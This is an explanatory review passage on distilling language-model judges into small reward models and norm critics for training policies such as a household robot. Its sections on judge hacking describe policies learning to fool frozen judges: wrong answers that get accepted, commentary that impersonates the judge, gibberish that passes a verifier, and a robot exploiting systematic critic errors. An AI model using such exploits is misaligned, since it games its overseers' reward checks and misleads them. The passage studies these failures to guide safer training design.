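Because soft labels preserve the teacher's doubt, they ought to help at the boundary, but the evidence is mixed. Lee, Seong and colleagues varied how soft the teacher's labels were with a temperature T, which changes a probability p to

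p_T = σ( log( p / (1 − p) ) / T )

At T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. As T approaches 0, it approaches 1, a hard label. Average AUPRC was highest with hard labels, so all the experiments used them.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reached a different conclusion using labels from people. They trained classifiers on either the majority vote (hard labels) or the full spread of votes (soft labels). On a dataset about politeness, which is close to a social norm, with about seven annotators per text, accuracy on a five-level scale was almost the same (52.00% with hard labels and 51.98% with soft ones). But the classifier trained on soft labels matched the spread of human opinion better (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.361 instead of 0.430). On a dataset about logical inference with 100 annotators per item, soft labels also raised accuracy,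 from 51.75% to 55.30%.

The two results are compatible. HarmAug graded its students against yes-or-no labels, so a student gained nothing by matching human disagreement. It also softened its labels with a formula that treats every 0.9 alike, whereas the annotators' votes show which texts people disagree about. Soft labels for a norm critic are therefore most likely to help when they reflect real variation, such as how the verdict varies across rewordings or across several teachers.

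A plain average may be the wrong way to combine a guard model's scores for a set of paraphrases. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models toward that average, the models became more consistent but slightly less accurate, because the average pushed their scores toward "safe". A more cautious target raised Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%.

Training can also mix both kinds of label. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) found that a mix worked better than either kind alone, though for models that write text. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) recommends relying more on the true label when the teacher splits its probability between labels. In one of its examples, the teacher gave a wrong diagnosis of a pupil's mathematical reasoning a probability of 0.53 and the right one 0.43.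 In another, it gave the wrong diagnosis 0.94, so a soft label would have shown almost no sign of the error. Unlike a pupil's error, which has a correct diagnosis, a contested norm may have no better label than a majority vote.

None of these experiments isolates the norm boundary. A direct test would distill the same norm critic once with hard labels and once with soft labels, then compare the two students on pairs of situations that differ in one morally relevant detail. It would also need human judgments of the same pairs to reveal errors the students inherited from the critic.

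### What an average hides once a policy starts training

High scores on existing benchmarks don't establish that a small classifier loses little accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier performed about as well as a far larger model that reasons before answering, and suggests that one reason may be that the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. If few test cases are borderline, a student can do badly on them and its average score will barely drop.

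The following figures are invented. Suppose a student agrees with its teacher on 99% of clear cases and 65% of borderline ones, and that 5% of the test cases are borderline. Its overall agreement is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 65% = 97.3%

Now suppose a policy trains on this student's scores until 40% of the situations it gets into are borderline. Agreement falls to

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 65% = 85.4%

The student hasn't changed, but its verdicts now differ from the teacher's more than five times as often (14.6% of cases instead of 2.7%).

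A shift in this direction is plausible because the penalty discourages the household robot from clear breaches but not from shortcuts that the student scores as acceptable. Many of those shortcuts will be borderline, such as crossing the bedroom when the sleeper is only dozing. The calculation may also overstate the student's accuracy, since agreement on borderline cases would fall below 65% if the policy learned to favor violations that the student misses.

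The test average can't reliably rank two students. A second hypothetical student, with 99.5% agreement on clear cases and 55% on borderline ones, also scores 97.3% on the test set, but only 81.7% when 40% of the cases are borderline.

To tell such students apart, a team has to measure agreement on borderline cases separately, but an ordinary test set contains too few of them. A set of 1,000 cases would include about 50, so a measured agreement rate of 65% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 borderline cases.

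## Scoring text with the large model or with its student

A fixed test set shows how closely a student copies its teacher, but not how the copying errors affect a policy trained on the student's scores. Measuring that effect requires training one policy with the teacher's scores as the reward and another with the student's. Few researchers have done both. The clearest comparison uses summaries of Reddit posts, and a 2026 study attempts the same comparison with moral questions.

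### Constitutional AI's preference model

Distilling a language model's verdicts under written rules started with chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to prefer the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. For each of 182,831 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, a chatbot wrote two answers. A language model then read both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and picked the less harmful answer.

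The student, called a preference model, learned from these verdicts and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Its score was the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than chatbots trained on human feedback.

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the teacher's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. When the teacher reasoned in writing first, it nearly always ended up close to 0 or 1. Limiting its labels to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 then gave the best results. The Bradley-Terry loss explains what this does. The student fits a label q best when

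f(A) − f(B) = log( q / (1 − q) )

To match a label of 0.99, the two scores must differ by 4.6, while for a label of 0.6 they must differ by only 0.41. The limit preserves the teacher's choice but discards most of the information about its confidence. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

HarmAug found instead that hard labels were best, but it tested a classifier on yes-or-no questions. When a student supplies the reward, its scores also determine how strongly the policy is pushed, so overconfident scores do more damage. The evidence is limited either way, since Bai and colleagues describe these improvements as qualitative.

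With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The student probably gave such phrases high scores in many conversations. The experiment doesn't show whether the teacher would have scored them lower, because Bai and colleagues didn't train a chatbot directly on the teacher's verdicts.

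### A judge against a student of the same size

Lee and colleagues did run both methods. For distillation, the teacher compared pairs of summaries and the student learned from its soft labels. For direct scoring, a language model rated each new summary from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. The program read off the probability P(i) that the model assigned to each rating i and took the weighted average:

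s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge assigns probability 0.5 to a rating of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 4, then the weighted average s is 6.7. The program rescales this to the range from −1 to 1, which gives about 0.27 if the rescaling is linear. Two summaries can have different averages even if 7 is the most likely rating for both.

The table shows how often human evaluators preferred each trained policy's summaries to those of the starting policy. PaLM 2 is a family of Google models from 2023, and L is the largest and XS the smallest of those used here. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, so the last column estimates the result for summaries of equal length.

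| Source of reward | Preferred to starting policy | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Student of PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| Student of PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS directly | 74% | 65% |

When evaluators saw summaries from the last two policies side by side, they preferred those from the directly scored policy 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids the student's errors in copying the large model and the student's scores becoming less reliable as the policy changes.

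The teacher, the student and the policy in that comparison were all PaLM 2 XS, so the student was no smaller or faster than its teacher. The result shows that distillation can make a policy worse even when the student is as large as the teacher. It doesn't measure how much more a policy would lose with a student a hundredth of the teacher's size.

Copying errors may not explain the gap either. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, while its student agreed on 66.4%. The two figures come from different test sets, but they give no sign that the student was the worse judge. (A student can beat a noisy teacher because training on many labels averages out some of the random errors.) With the larger teacher, the student did score lower:

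| Task | PaLM 2 L, agreement with people | Its student |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The loss on summaries is probably overstated, because the teacher's test there included only pairs on which human raters were confident.

Besides staleness, the form of the question could explain the 60%. The teacher compared two summaries when it labelled data for the student, but rated one at a time when it scored directly. Rating a single summary also avoids the position bias that made PaLM 2 XS poor at comparing pairs. Training a student on the ratings would have separated the effect of the question from the effect of distillation, but Lee and colleagues didn't do this.

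For a team on a budget, the more useful comparison is between the table's first and last rows, where a small model scoring directly did at least as well as the student of a much larger one. In helpful dialogue, too, evaluators preferred the policy trained with direct scores from PaLM 2 XS to the starting policy 66% of the time, against 63% for the policy trained with PaLM 2 L's student. The differences are small, and nobody compared these policies head to head, but the results weaken the argument that distillation is worthwhile because it lets a team use a stronger teacher. Norms might be different, since judging them may require a stronger teacher than judging summaries does. Lee and colleagues didn't try direct scoring on harmless dialogue, their closest task to judging norms.

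The student's accuracy was also a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained with it. A student trained on labels from a short prompt agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on labels from a detailed prompt. Yet evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate student 59% of the time.

### Staleness

Lee and colleagues' staleness argument, described earlier, depends on the student having learned from the initial policy's output. At first, the household robot might either cross the bedroom or take the corridor. After some training, it might wait at the bedroom door until the sleeper stirs and then cross. The student's training data has no labels for situations with a half-awake person, so the student must extrapolate to score this behavior.

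Their own experiment doesn't quite fit this account. The student of PaLM 2 XS learned from an existing OpenAI collection of summaries written by other models, so the policy's text was somewhat unfamiliar to it from the first step. They also didn't report whether the student's accuracy fell as training went on. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, generated their harmful and harmless answers with the same model that began reinforcement learning, and they expected this to keep the student's data relevant at least early in training.

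Other work gives better evidence of staleness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites early experiments in which agents learned to exploit frozen reward models, whose loopholes stayed open because the models received no new feedback. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model gets worse at telling a policy's responses apart as those responses shift during training.

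*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem, though in image generation. At training step k, it computes

ρ(k) = rank correlation between the frozen scorer's scores and an outside panel's scores, on images from the current policy

The panel shares no parameters with the scorer. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the images in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation fell during training. It could have fallen because the images were unfamiliar, because the policy had found images that the scorer overrates, or because all the images had become so similar in quality that their order was mostly noise. A team could run the same check on a norm student by running the teacher on a few hundred recent actions at regular intervals, and retrain the student when agreement drops.

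Scoring text directly with the large model avoids the student's staleness, because the large model was never trained on the early policy's behavior. But the large model is usually frozen too, and the policy can still shift toward behavior that the large model scores inaccurately.

### Five moral theories and two rewards

*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ETHICS, the benchmark whose everyday scenarios were used to train the RoBERTa conscience. ETHICS covers commonsense morality, virtue ethics, utilitarianism (which action or outcome brings more well-being), deontology and justice. People supplied the correct answers.

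The policy was Flan-T5-XL, a Google language model with about 3 billion parameters. It had to choose an answer and justify it.

1. The policy learned from 3,000 cases with the correct answers, which is ordinary supervised training.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and the older Llama 2 wrote justifications for the same cases. Gemini then picked the better justification in each pair.
3. For each theory, a student with 410 million parameters (Pythia-410M) learned to give the chosen justification a higher score.
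4. Reinforcement learning trained a separate policy for each theory, using PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward came either from the student or directly from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the policy's choice matched the human answer. Each case offers two options, so guessing should get about 50%.

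| Theory | Untrained | Supervised training | Distilled student | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3 | 96.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| Deontology | 51.2 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Justice | 57.9 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 |

Supervised training helped in every theory except deontology. The 96.9% figure is inflated because an option's position in the utilitarian cases gave away the answer. The untrained model also often produced incoherent or irrelevant text, so some of the other gains may come from learning to answer at all.

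Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of this, whichever reward it used. The paper's text lists justice among the theories in which direct scoring did slightly better, but its table shows the distilled student ahead by 2.5 points. According to the table, the student did better in three theories and direct scoring in two. With 2,704 justice cases in the test set, even the largest of these gaps is about the size of the margin of error.

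The near-tie is also weak evidence that distillation works as well as direct scoring, mainly because both methods failed, so comparing them can't show which is better. The methods relied on different large models, since the student learned from Gemini's preferences while GPT-OSS gave the direct scores. Direct scoring could use all of the training cases for reinforcement learning, while distillation had to set some aside to train the student.

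### Why both policies fell back

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame the rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, both judges gave scores between 0.0 and 0.3 even to good justifications. They suggest that the policies discovered that generic text like the untrained model's earned more, and so engaged in reward hacking. (Their results section calls the scores miscalibrated, but their conclusion calls the feedback well calibrated.)

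Low scores alone can't produce this result. In algorithms such as PPO, each response changes the policy roughly in proportion to

(r − b) · ∇ log π

where r is the reward, b is the reward the algorithm expected, and ∇ log π is the change that makes the response more likely. If a judge takes 0.7 off every score, b falls by 0.7 too and the update stays the same. Only differences between scores matter.

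Scores in a narrow range could be a problem because the differences between them are small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model's scores for a policy's responses vary little, training improves the policy slowly, however accurate the reward model is. But slow training should leave a policy near its starting point, and in virtue ethics the policies fell from 78.6% to about 56%.

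The reward-hacking explanation also conflicts with the study's other results. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues used the trained students to judge pairs of responses. The next table shows how often the student preferred each policy's response to the supervised-only policy's response. The first column is 100 minus the published figure, because the published figure counts wins for supervised training.

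| Theory | Untrained | Distilled student | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 28.3% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 25.9% | 49.1% | 26.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 30.9% | 25.6% | 32.3% |
| Deontology | 16.8% | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| Justice | 26.3% | 48.4% | 27.3% |

The students scored the supervised policy above the untrained model in at least 69% of pairs in every theory, so drifting back toward the untrained model was unlikely to raise a policy's score. A policy that hacks its reward should also win most comparisons with its own starting point when judged by the student that supplies its reward, and none of the distilled policies did. The study treats the 49.1% in virtue ethics as clear evidence of hacking, but it is roughly a tie. These percentages count wins and ignore margins, so the average reward could still have risen. The study doesn't report average rewards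 before and after training, which would show whether it did.

The results look more like a training failure. All ten accuracy figures after reinforcement learning are within 1.6 points of the untrained model's, and the directly scored policies also match it almost exactly in the win rates. Two judges with different loopholes would be unlikely to return policies to the untrained model's performance in all five theories. Reinforcement learning may have started from the untrained weights by mistake and barely changed them. The study describes supervised training as the first stage and reports no such error, so this is only a guess.

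Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues also suggest that Flan-T5-XL was too weak to learn from such demanding judges. A stronger policy might well do better, but this one had already reached 78.6% in virtue ethics, so it could give many more right answers than it did at the end.

### A student that may have learned to recognize the writer

The students ranked pairs of justifications with between 64% and 94% accuracy, which the study presents as a success. But in every test pair, the "better" justification came from Gemini and the "worse" one from Llama 2, so a student could get a perfect score by recognizing Gemini's style without learning anything about ethics.

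Recognizing a model's style is easy. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of five chatbots, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, had written a text. The best classifier was right 97.1% of the time, where chance is 20%, and one built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 92.1%. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased the text. They didn't test Gemini against Llama 2, but telling those two apart would probably be no harder for a 410-million-parameter student.

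The results for justice and virtue ethics support this suspicion. The published accuracies are 93.75% and 71.10%, but according to a footnote, these are inverted. The students ranked Gemini's text first in only 6.25% of the justice pairs and 28.90% of the virtue pairs. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues inverted the figures because the "rejected" justifications for these theories were more detailed. The justice student had clearly learned to tell the two writers apart, or long answers from short ones, but neither skill is the same as judging whether a justification is morally sound.

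Inverting the accuracy in a table doesn't change the reward the policy received. If Gemini's text really was better, the justice student rewarded the policy for the worse kind of justification in 94% of cases. If Llama 2's more detailed text was better, the student was right and the test's labels were wrong. Human judgments of a few hundred pairs would show which text was better.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that learning to recognize the writer instead of the norm can make a model less safe. They trained six small language models directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model itself wrote the rejected ones, a simple classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly. Models trained on these pairs gave seriously harmful answers to 30% to 66% of prompts designed to break their safeguards,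 compared with 1% to 29% when the model wrote both answers and a reward model picked the better one. Matching the length, format or relevance of the answers didn't fix the problem, so removing obvious differences between two writers may not be enough.

For a norm student, it is safer to have the same program or model write both descriptions in each pair, such as the robot crossing the bedroom and the robot taking the corridor. Each test pair also needs a single source, or the accuracy figure will not reflect the problem.

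### Unrelated preferences in a judge's scores

A judge's scores can also carry preferences unrelated to the task. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small policies write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was usually the policy's own base model with an added preference for one animal, and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to each list. In 17 of 48 setups, the policy's preference moved toward the judge's animal, compared with a policy whose judge favored a different animal, although the lists never named either. A typical shift was small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or had 8 billion parameters. They also tried judges that favored rude or harsh answers. Some policies began to describe themselves as ruder or harsher,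 but their implied choices moved by at most about one percentage point.

Distillation doesn't necessarily block this. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a judge with a favorite animal choose only between lists of numbers, and a policy trained on those choices still shifted toward the animal. However, they selected the pairs to make the judge's bias as visible as possible, and they trained the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. A norm critic that gives yes-or-no verdicts on described actions would probably transmit less than either setup. If transfer depends on the judge and the policy being closely related models, a student from a third model family might filter out some of what remains, but neither study tested one.

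## How a policy fools the original language-model judge

To tell whether a student is easier to exploit than its teacher, we need to know how easily a policy can exploit the teacher. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this for ordinary language models with no training as judges. (This is not the Wang who ran the grid experiments.) The task was grade-school mathematics, where an answer key can serve as the gold judge.

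### A reward without an answer key

The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. Wang then trained them with a frozen language model's score as the only reward.

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The judge reads the problem and one solution, but not the correct answer. The prompt asks whether the final answer is correct, yes or no.
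3. The program subtracts the judge's raw score (logit) for "No" from its raw score for "Yes" and converts the difference into a reward between 0 and 1:

G = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

reward = σ( a·G + b )

4. The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes solutions more likely if they score above the average of the eight.

Wang calibrated the judge by fitting the constants a and b to solutions from before this training, using the answer key, so that the reward starts out close to the probability that a solution is right. The correction can be large. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the slope was about 0.11, so a rise of 10 in G multiplies the judge's own odds on "Yes" by 22,000 but the calibrated odds by only 3.

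The judge accepts a solution if its reward reaches a threshold, which Wang set so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. Let F be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and F₀ that share before training. The fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

An h of 0 means the judge does no worse than it did at the start, and an h of 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, so h = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81. For a norm critic, F would be the share of violations it misses.

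### Twelve pairings and a control

Wang trained both policies against four judges and added four more pairings later, with two to four runs of each. In the table, AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the judge separates the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training. The table gives accuracy and acceptance on test problems before training and at step 150. The final fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150, and the last column gives the number of steps until h reached 0.3.

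| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy | Acceptance | Final fooled fraction | Steps to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 | 22.5 |
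| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.80 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 | 23.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 | 12.9 |
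| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.47 | not logged | 0.98 | 18.0 |
| Answer key (control) | 0.5B | – | 0.33 → 0.32 | – | – | – |
| Answer key (control) | 1.5B | – | 0.61 → 0.65 | – | – | – |

With the 1.5B Qwen judge, the smaller policy ended up solving 9% of the problems while the judge accepted all of its answers. With the 7B judge, acceptance rose from 0.47 to 0.58, but accuracy stayed flat. No pairing improved average test accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point.

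In a control run, Wang rewarded correct answers instead. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points on a bigger set of 500 problems, so the training recipe can teach it something that the judges' rewards didn't. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from zero, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge isn't evidence against that judge. Its collapse under the weaker judges is still evidence against them.

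A team watching only the training runs could easily have missed the problem, because in 11 of the 12 pairings the solutions the policy sampled during training became more accurate at first. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the policy was mostly giving its usual answer more consistently, with no detectable improvement in that answer.

The accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 first went wrong in how they set up the problem and 54 in arithmetic. The accepted answers were shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge rejected, so the policies weren't fooling the judge by writing more.

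*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 models trained on their own judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy, which Zhou had kept low by suppressing written reasoning, stayed near 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and 55% of the wrong answers won unanimous approval from a panel of three judges. Wang's results on transfer between judges were more mixed. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that fooled the larger Qwen judges did.

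### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Wang designed the study to address a dispute about what makes a judge easy to exploit. One view is that what matters most is how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, similarly model the success of oversight as a function of the difference in capability. The other view is that the judge's own quality matters most, regardless of which policy it scores.

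Kenton and colleagues used much larger models than Wang. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers, and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained commentary in which it impersonated the judge or another participant.

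Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words led the policy to exploit it sooner. Both views predict this, because weakening a judge reduces both its quality and its lead over the policy. Wang's comparisons within a model family have the same ambiguity. The larger judge ended with a lower fooled fraction in all three families, but it also had a larger lead over the same policy.

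To separate the two, Wang compared pairings in which the better judge had the smaller lead. The study defines the lead, or capability gap, as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log( x / (1 − x) )

The gap alone can't explain how fast a policy fools its judge. In two comparisons, the pairing with the larger gap was fooled in fewer steps, when it should have taken at least as long if the gap determined the speed. The smaller policy with the 3B Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40, and its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 17 steps. The larger policy with the 7B judge has a gap of 1.49 and took 45 steps. The first pairing's final fooled fraction was also twice as high. The difference was smaller in the second comparison, where a pairing with a gap of 1.76 took 14 steps and one with a gap of 0.99 took 22.5.

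The results in the table also suggest that the judge's quality is the better explanation for how far the exploitation goes. Switching policies under the same judge changed the final fooled fraction by at most 0.16, while replacing the 1.5B Qwen judge with the 7B one lowered it by 0.55 or more. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the gap it was −0.30, with an interval that included zero.

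However, twelve pairings can't settle the dispute. The interval for the difference between those two correlations reaches zero, and for speed neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Much of the difficulty comes from the formula, because policy accuracy takes only two values. For either policy, the gap and the AUC therefore rank the judges in the same order, so only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the two measures. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations.

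The study also barely covers the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it was only slightly weaker, solving 58.5% of the test problems while the policy solved 61%. Its final fooled fraction was 0.98, but the 1.5B Qwen judge reached 0.97 with the same policy, so there was almost no room for a worse result.

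Other studies that varied the sizes of both models don't resolve the question either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion against the same reward model, though it also mentions internal results that contradict this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that enlarging the judge can keep improving the policy even when the judge is already the larger of the two. That supports using a strong judge, but enlarging the judge again increases both its quality and its lead over the policy.

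Judge quality, at least as AUC measures it, also does not fully explain the fooled fraction. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B had almost the same AUC with the smaller policy (0.842 and 0.844), but their final fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.82. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the more accurate judge was easier to fool. Fine-tuning a small model to check answers against a reference improved its accuracy on a fixed test. But a policy trained against the fine-tuned model learned to fool it with gibberish or a single curly bracket, which did not happen when the original model was the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers an explanation, which is that a judge's weakness does no harm until the policy happens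 to produce an output that exploits it. In its experiments, the loophole that a policy exploited first was usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced the pattern before training, and how often the judge accepted it.

### What should carry over to norms

Wang's numbers shouldn't carry over to norm judges. The policies were tiny, and the judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered in one word without reasoning, so a current frontier model might be much harder to fool. None of the judges had learned from another judge's labels, so the study doesn't measure how much exploitability distillation adds. Wang also used the checkable answers in mathematics to calibrate the reward, set the threshold and compute the fooled fraction, and norms have no such answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments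 from sound ones when there is no objective truth.

If a program writes the descriptions the critic reads, a household robot would have fewer ways to fool its critic than Wang's policies had to fool the judge. It couldn't impersonate the judge or write a plausible excuse, so it could exploit the critic only through its choice of actions. But it would have more to gain, because it would save time whenever it crossed the bedroom unpenalized, whereas Wang's policies gained only the judge's score from a wrong answer.

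The way training turns a judge's occasional mistakes into frequent ones should carry over. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Suppose the critic misses one in ten bedroom violations at random. The three steps through the bedroom then bring an average penalty of 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is still more than the 0.25 the shortcut saves, so the robot takes the corridor. Now suppose the critic misses only the crossings the robot makes with its lights off, which are one in ten at first. The overall error rate starts out the same, but the robot can learn to switch off its lights and cross without any penalty.

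This argument applies whenever the judge's errors are systematic and the policy sometimes produces the behavior that triggers them, even without a mathematical answer key. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main point on arithmetic tasks, where the pattern of wrongly accepted answers, rather than the overall error rate, determined whether training stalled or collapsed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence from tasks without a checkable answer. A small Qwen3 judge quickly gave its policy higher rewards, while a larger judge's scores for that policy showed only limited improvement.

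Wang's ranking of judges probably applies here too, but less strongly. A critic that better separates violations from acceptable actions should leave a policy less to exploit, but a team can't tell from a single accuracy figure which violations the critic misses. The team can look for these before training by having people label a sample of the policy's own actions, including rare ones, and checking whether the missed violations have something in common.

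The most effective defense in these experiments is harder to apply to norm judgments. Zhou had the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. A norm critic could likewise decide what the robot should do before reading what it did. But the robot may have several acceptable options, such as taking the corridor, knocking first or waiting, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer. The critic would have to set a standard in advance that covers all the acceptable options, and Zhou leaves that extension to future work.

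## What happens when a policy is trained against a distilled judge

Wang's judges were ordinary language models, so a policy that fooled one had found a weakness in that model. But a distilled student can be wrong either because it failed to match its teacher's judgments or because it learned its teacher's mistakes.

### Imitation error and inherited error

For any action, let h be the correct verdict (1 for a breach, 0 for none), t the teacher's verdict and s the student's. Then

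s − h = (s − t) + (t − h)

The first bracket is the imitation error and the second is the inherited error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, makes a similar division. Its experiments measure what goes wrong when a reward model departs from its labels. They don't capture the mismatch between the labels and what people want, which the paper mentions as a further problem.

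Suppose the household robot can fetch the medicine in three ways. Crossing the bedroom saves time worth 0.25, and the full penalty for crossing is 0.30, so each crossing earns 0.25 − 0.30 × verdict relative to taking the corridor. The verdicts below are invented.

| Action | Correct verdict | Teacher | Student | Imitation error | Inherited error | Reward from teacher | Reward from student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
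| Take the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross with the lights off | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Ask the sleeper for permission, then cross | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

If the verdicts were correct, both crossings would earn −0.05 and the robot would take the corridor. When trained on the student, it instead crosses with its lights off, where the student's imitation error is largest. If somebody notices this and retrains the student until it matches the teacher on dark crossings, the robot asks the sleeper for permission, gets no answer and goes in anyway. A robot trained directly on the teacher would do the same, because the student now matches the teacher on all three actions.

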